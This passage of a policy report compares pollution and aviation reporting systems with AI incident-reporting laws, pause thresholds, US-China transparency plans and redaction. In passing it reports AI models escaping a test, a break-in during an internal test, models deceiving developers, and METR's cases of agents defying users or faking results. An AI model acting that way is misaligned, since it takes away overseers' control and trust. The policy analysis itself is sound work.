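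It is much harder to say how much of the 45% was due to publication. The first reports covered 1987, so nobody has comparable earlier figures, and S₀, the path releases would have taken without the inventory, is unknown. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and governments were phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, both of which could have cut releases without the inventory. Some of the reported fall may not have happened. Lori Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories dropping below the level at which they had to report. If the same were true nationally, the 45% could shrink to about 27%, before allowing for the other laws. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with government air monitors and found that some of the reported reductions didn't show up in the air.

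The inventory still gives decent evidence that publication can lead to restraint without a ban. But it reports amounts in pounds, which people can compare between factories and from year to year, and AI incidents have no such unit.

Aviation relies on confidential reports instead. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood their clearance to descend and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to their regulator. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten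 days. The system now gets roughly 100,000 reports a year.

Flying has become much safer since then, but better warning equipment and training also contributed. The number of reports can't be used to measure how much reporting helped, because a rise could mean that flying became more dangerous or that pilots became more willing to report.

Confidential information can also go unused. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that government records already contained 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft there since October 2021, 85 of them extremely close. No newspaper had been pressing the FAA about those figures.

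### Proposals for reporting AI incidents

Legislators and researchers have mostly borrowed from the aviation model, with reports going to a government body first.

| Law or proposal | Deadline | Does it cover incidents without harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Partly |
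| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | Yes, for some internal models |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Yes, in three of its four categories |
| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours | Yes |

The details come from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) and PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. *Congress moves at tech pace* is the source for the FRONTIER Act's categories.

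*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the shortest reporting deadline, 24 hours. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an extreme threat. The case might claim, for example, that the model can't help a technically minded amateur find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anything that weakened a claim would count as an incident, even if nobody got hurt, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency. The agency could coordinate containment, investigate the cause, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. That requirement could make other developers more careful after one company's failure, without making the method public.

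Sidhu and colleagues found gaps at every stage of existing incident reporting. The EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, define incidents by harm that has already happened, while other definitions include near misses. No widely used system collects reports of AI near misses, as aviation's does. Governments also haven't settled whether a report should explain the cause or just flag a case for investigation. Automated monitoring isn't enough either, since humans reported 38.3% of the incidents in one study of generative AI cloud services.

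Ortega's proposal also covers only models that the public can use, a gap that matters more for the events of 2026. He notes that developers could write similar cases for internal models. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. SB 53 might have missed it too, because nobody was hurt and the law's main exception to its harm requirement is for models that deceive their own developer. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

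Companies also need a reason to report honestly. According to PolicyRisk (2026), the AI Incident Reporting Act would bar courts and agencies from using material against a developer that created it only for a report. This protection resembles the FAA's waiver. The bill's penalty would be up to $2 million per violation for each day the violation continues. For a company with sales of $50 billion a year, $2 million is about 21 minutes' revenue. A developer that expected a report to delay its next model might well prefer to pay the fine.

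### Thresholds that trigger a pause

After the government receives a report, somebody still has to decide what to do about it. One way to avoid arguing over that decision is to agree in advance that a particular finding, such as a model reaching a set level of hacking ability, will stop development until certain safeguards are in place.

The closest thing to a test was OpenAI's August pause. The company's safety framework already required it to slow down because of Astra's possible hacking ability, so the pause didn't need a vote. But the Hugging Face break-in was also a reason for it.

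OpenAI writes and interprets its own framework, and a company can change its own rules when they become inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge in February. A threshold also gives the developer a reason to test less thoroughly, because a bad result has consequences for the company. The threshold may also measure the wrong thing. A limit on hacking ability wouldn't have stopped Anthropic's three break-ins, which needed only basic techniques.

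A public threshold also advertises any model that crosses it, and rivals that don't have to stop could respond by hurrying.

A threshold that applied to every developer would reduce that problem. On 4 September three state legislators, including Alex Bores, called on the companies to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing framework that outside parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Antitrust law might prevent such an agreement unless the government sets the rules. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write thresholds for automated AI research. If a threshold were crossed, the government would consider moving researchers and computing power to safer work, but development wouldn't stop automatically. They aren't certain that even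 this would do more good than harm.

### Mutual transparency between the United States and China

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario recommending a deal in which the United States and China slow down together. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Companies would then be disclosing information to everyone at once, before anything goes wrong.

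Under the version the group prefers, companies would do frontier research in data centres that both governments monitor. Anyone could read the code, see the experiments and pay to run their own. To make the weights harder to steal, the data centres would send out at most about one megabyte per second. At that speed, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy out, by this report's calculation, so the limit helps only if someone notices the theft in that time.

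The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that publishing companies' algorithms would remove much of the reason to race. Companies try to find better algorithms because a secret algorithm gives them an advantage over competitors. If competitors could copy each new algorithm immediately, a company would gain little from developing, say, a model whose reasoning humans can't read. Outsiders could also catch dangerous practices that a few government auditors might miss.

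The plan accepts that total transparency would benefit secret projects. It roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak, while noting that the estimate doesn't come from security experts. It still recommends total transparency because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects. It also concedes that companies might avoid research that would make them look bad.

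Another problem with sharing algorithms is that it would bring rivals closer together, and the race models suggest that a close race between hostile rivals can be the most dangerous kind. The plan depends on joint limits to stop either side from cutting corners, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan doesn't explain how the two governments would agree on them. In the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping settle a dispute over a new training method by threatening and yelling at each other. The critique also argues that China, which is strong in many other industries, probably wouldn't think it needed such an invasive deal, and warns that governments could read most of what people ask AI systems. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal.

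Verification is also immature. Fist and colleagues write that, by some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists proving a negative among the main challenges, since a country would have to prove that it had no hidden project. Domestic obstacles may be even larger. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by the METR researcher who worked on its risk report, points out that total transparency would require companies to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead.

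### Publishing the failure and withholding the method

Redaction, which means publishing that something failed but withholding how, is a compromise that works well for most incidents. People can understand that OpenAI's models escaped from a test without knowing which vulnerability the models used, and rivals learn little they couldn't have guessed.

It works less well for research. The AI Futures Project also considered a filtered system, in which researchers work inside a secure boundary and only approved reports come out. It estimated that 47% of algorithmic progress would still leak, because researchers go home and remember what they learned. Cutting that to 14% would mean preventing them from leaving or communicating with anyone outside.

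The other weakness is that outsiders can't tell whether a missing passage protected a method or hid something embarrassing. METR tried to solve this by reading the full information and stating whether the deletions mattered to its conclusions. Except where the report noted otherwise, it found that they didn't. But it admitted that this was a subjective judgment, that companies could leave the project silently before approving any disclosures, and that it had sometimes held back unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and weren't central to its assessment. It also needed good relationships with the companies, which could manage without it.

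Planned Obsolescence describes how redaction also limited what METR could find. METR had to justify each question by its connection to the risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. For months only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence, and when others finally saw it, they raised points that the few had missed.

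METR has since called for independent investigations of serious incidents that would let outsiders run the models involved and examine the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents defying users, escaping tests or faking results.

The Toxics Release Inventory has a simpler check. A factory can leave a chemical's name out of its public report as a trade secret, but it must give the government the full report and justify the deletion. An AI law could likewise require developers to send the complete incident report to a regulator and publish a redacted one. The regulator could compare the two without the developer's permission, though its files would be an attractive target for foreign spies.
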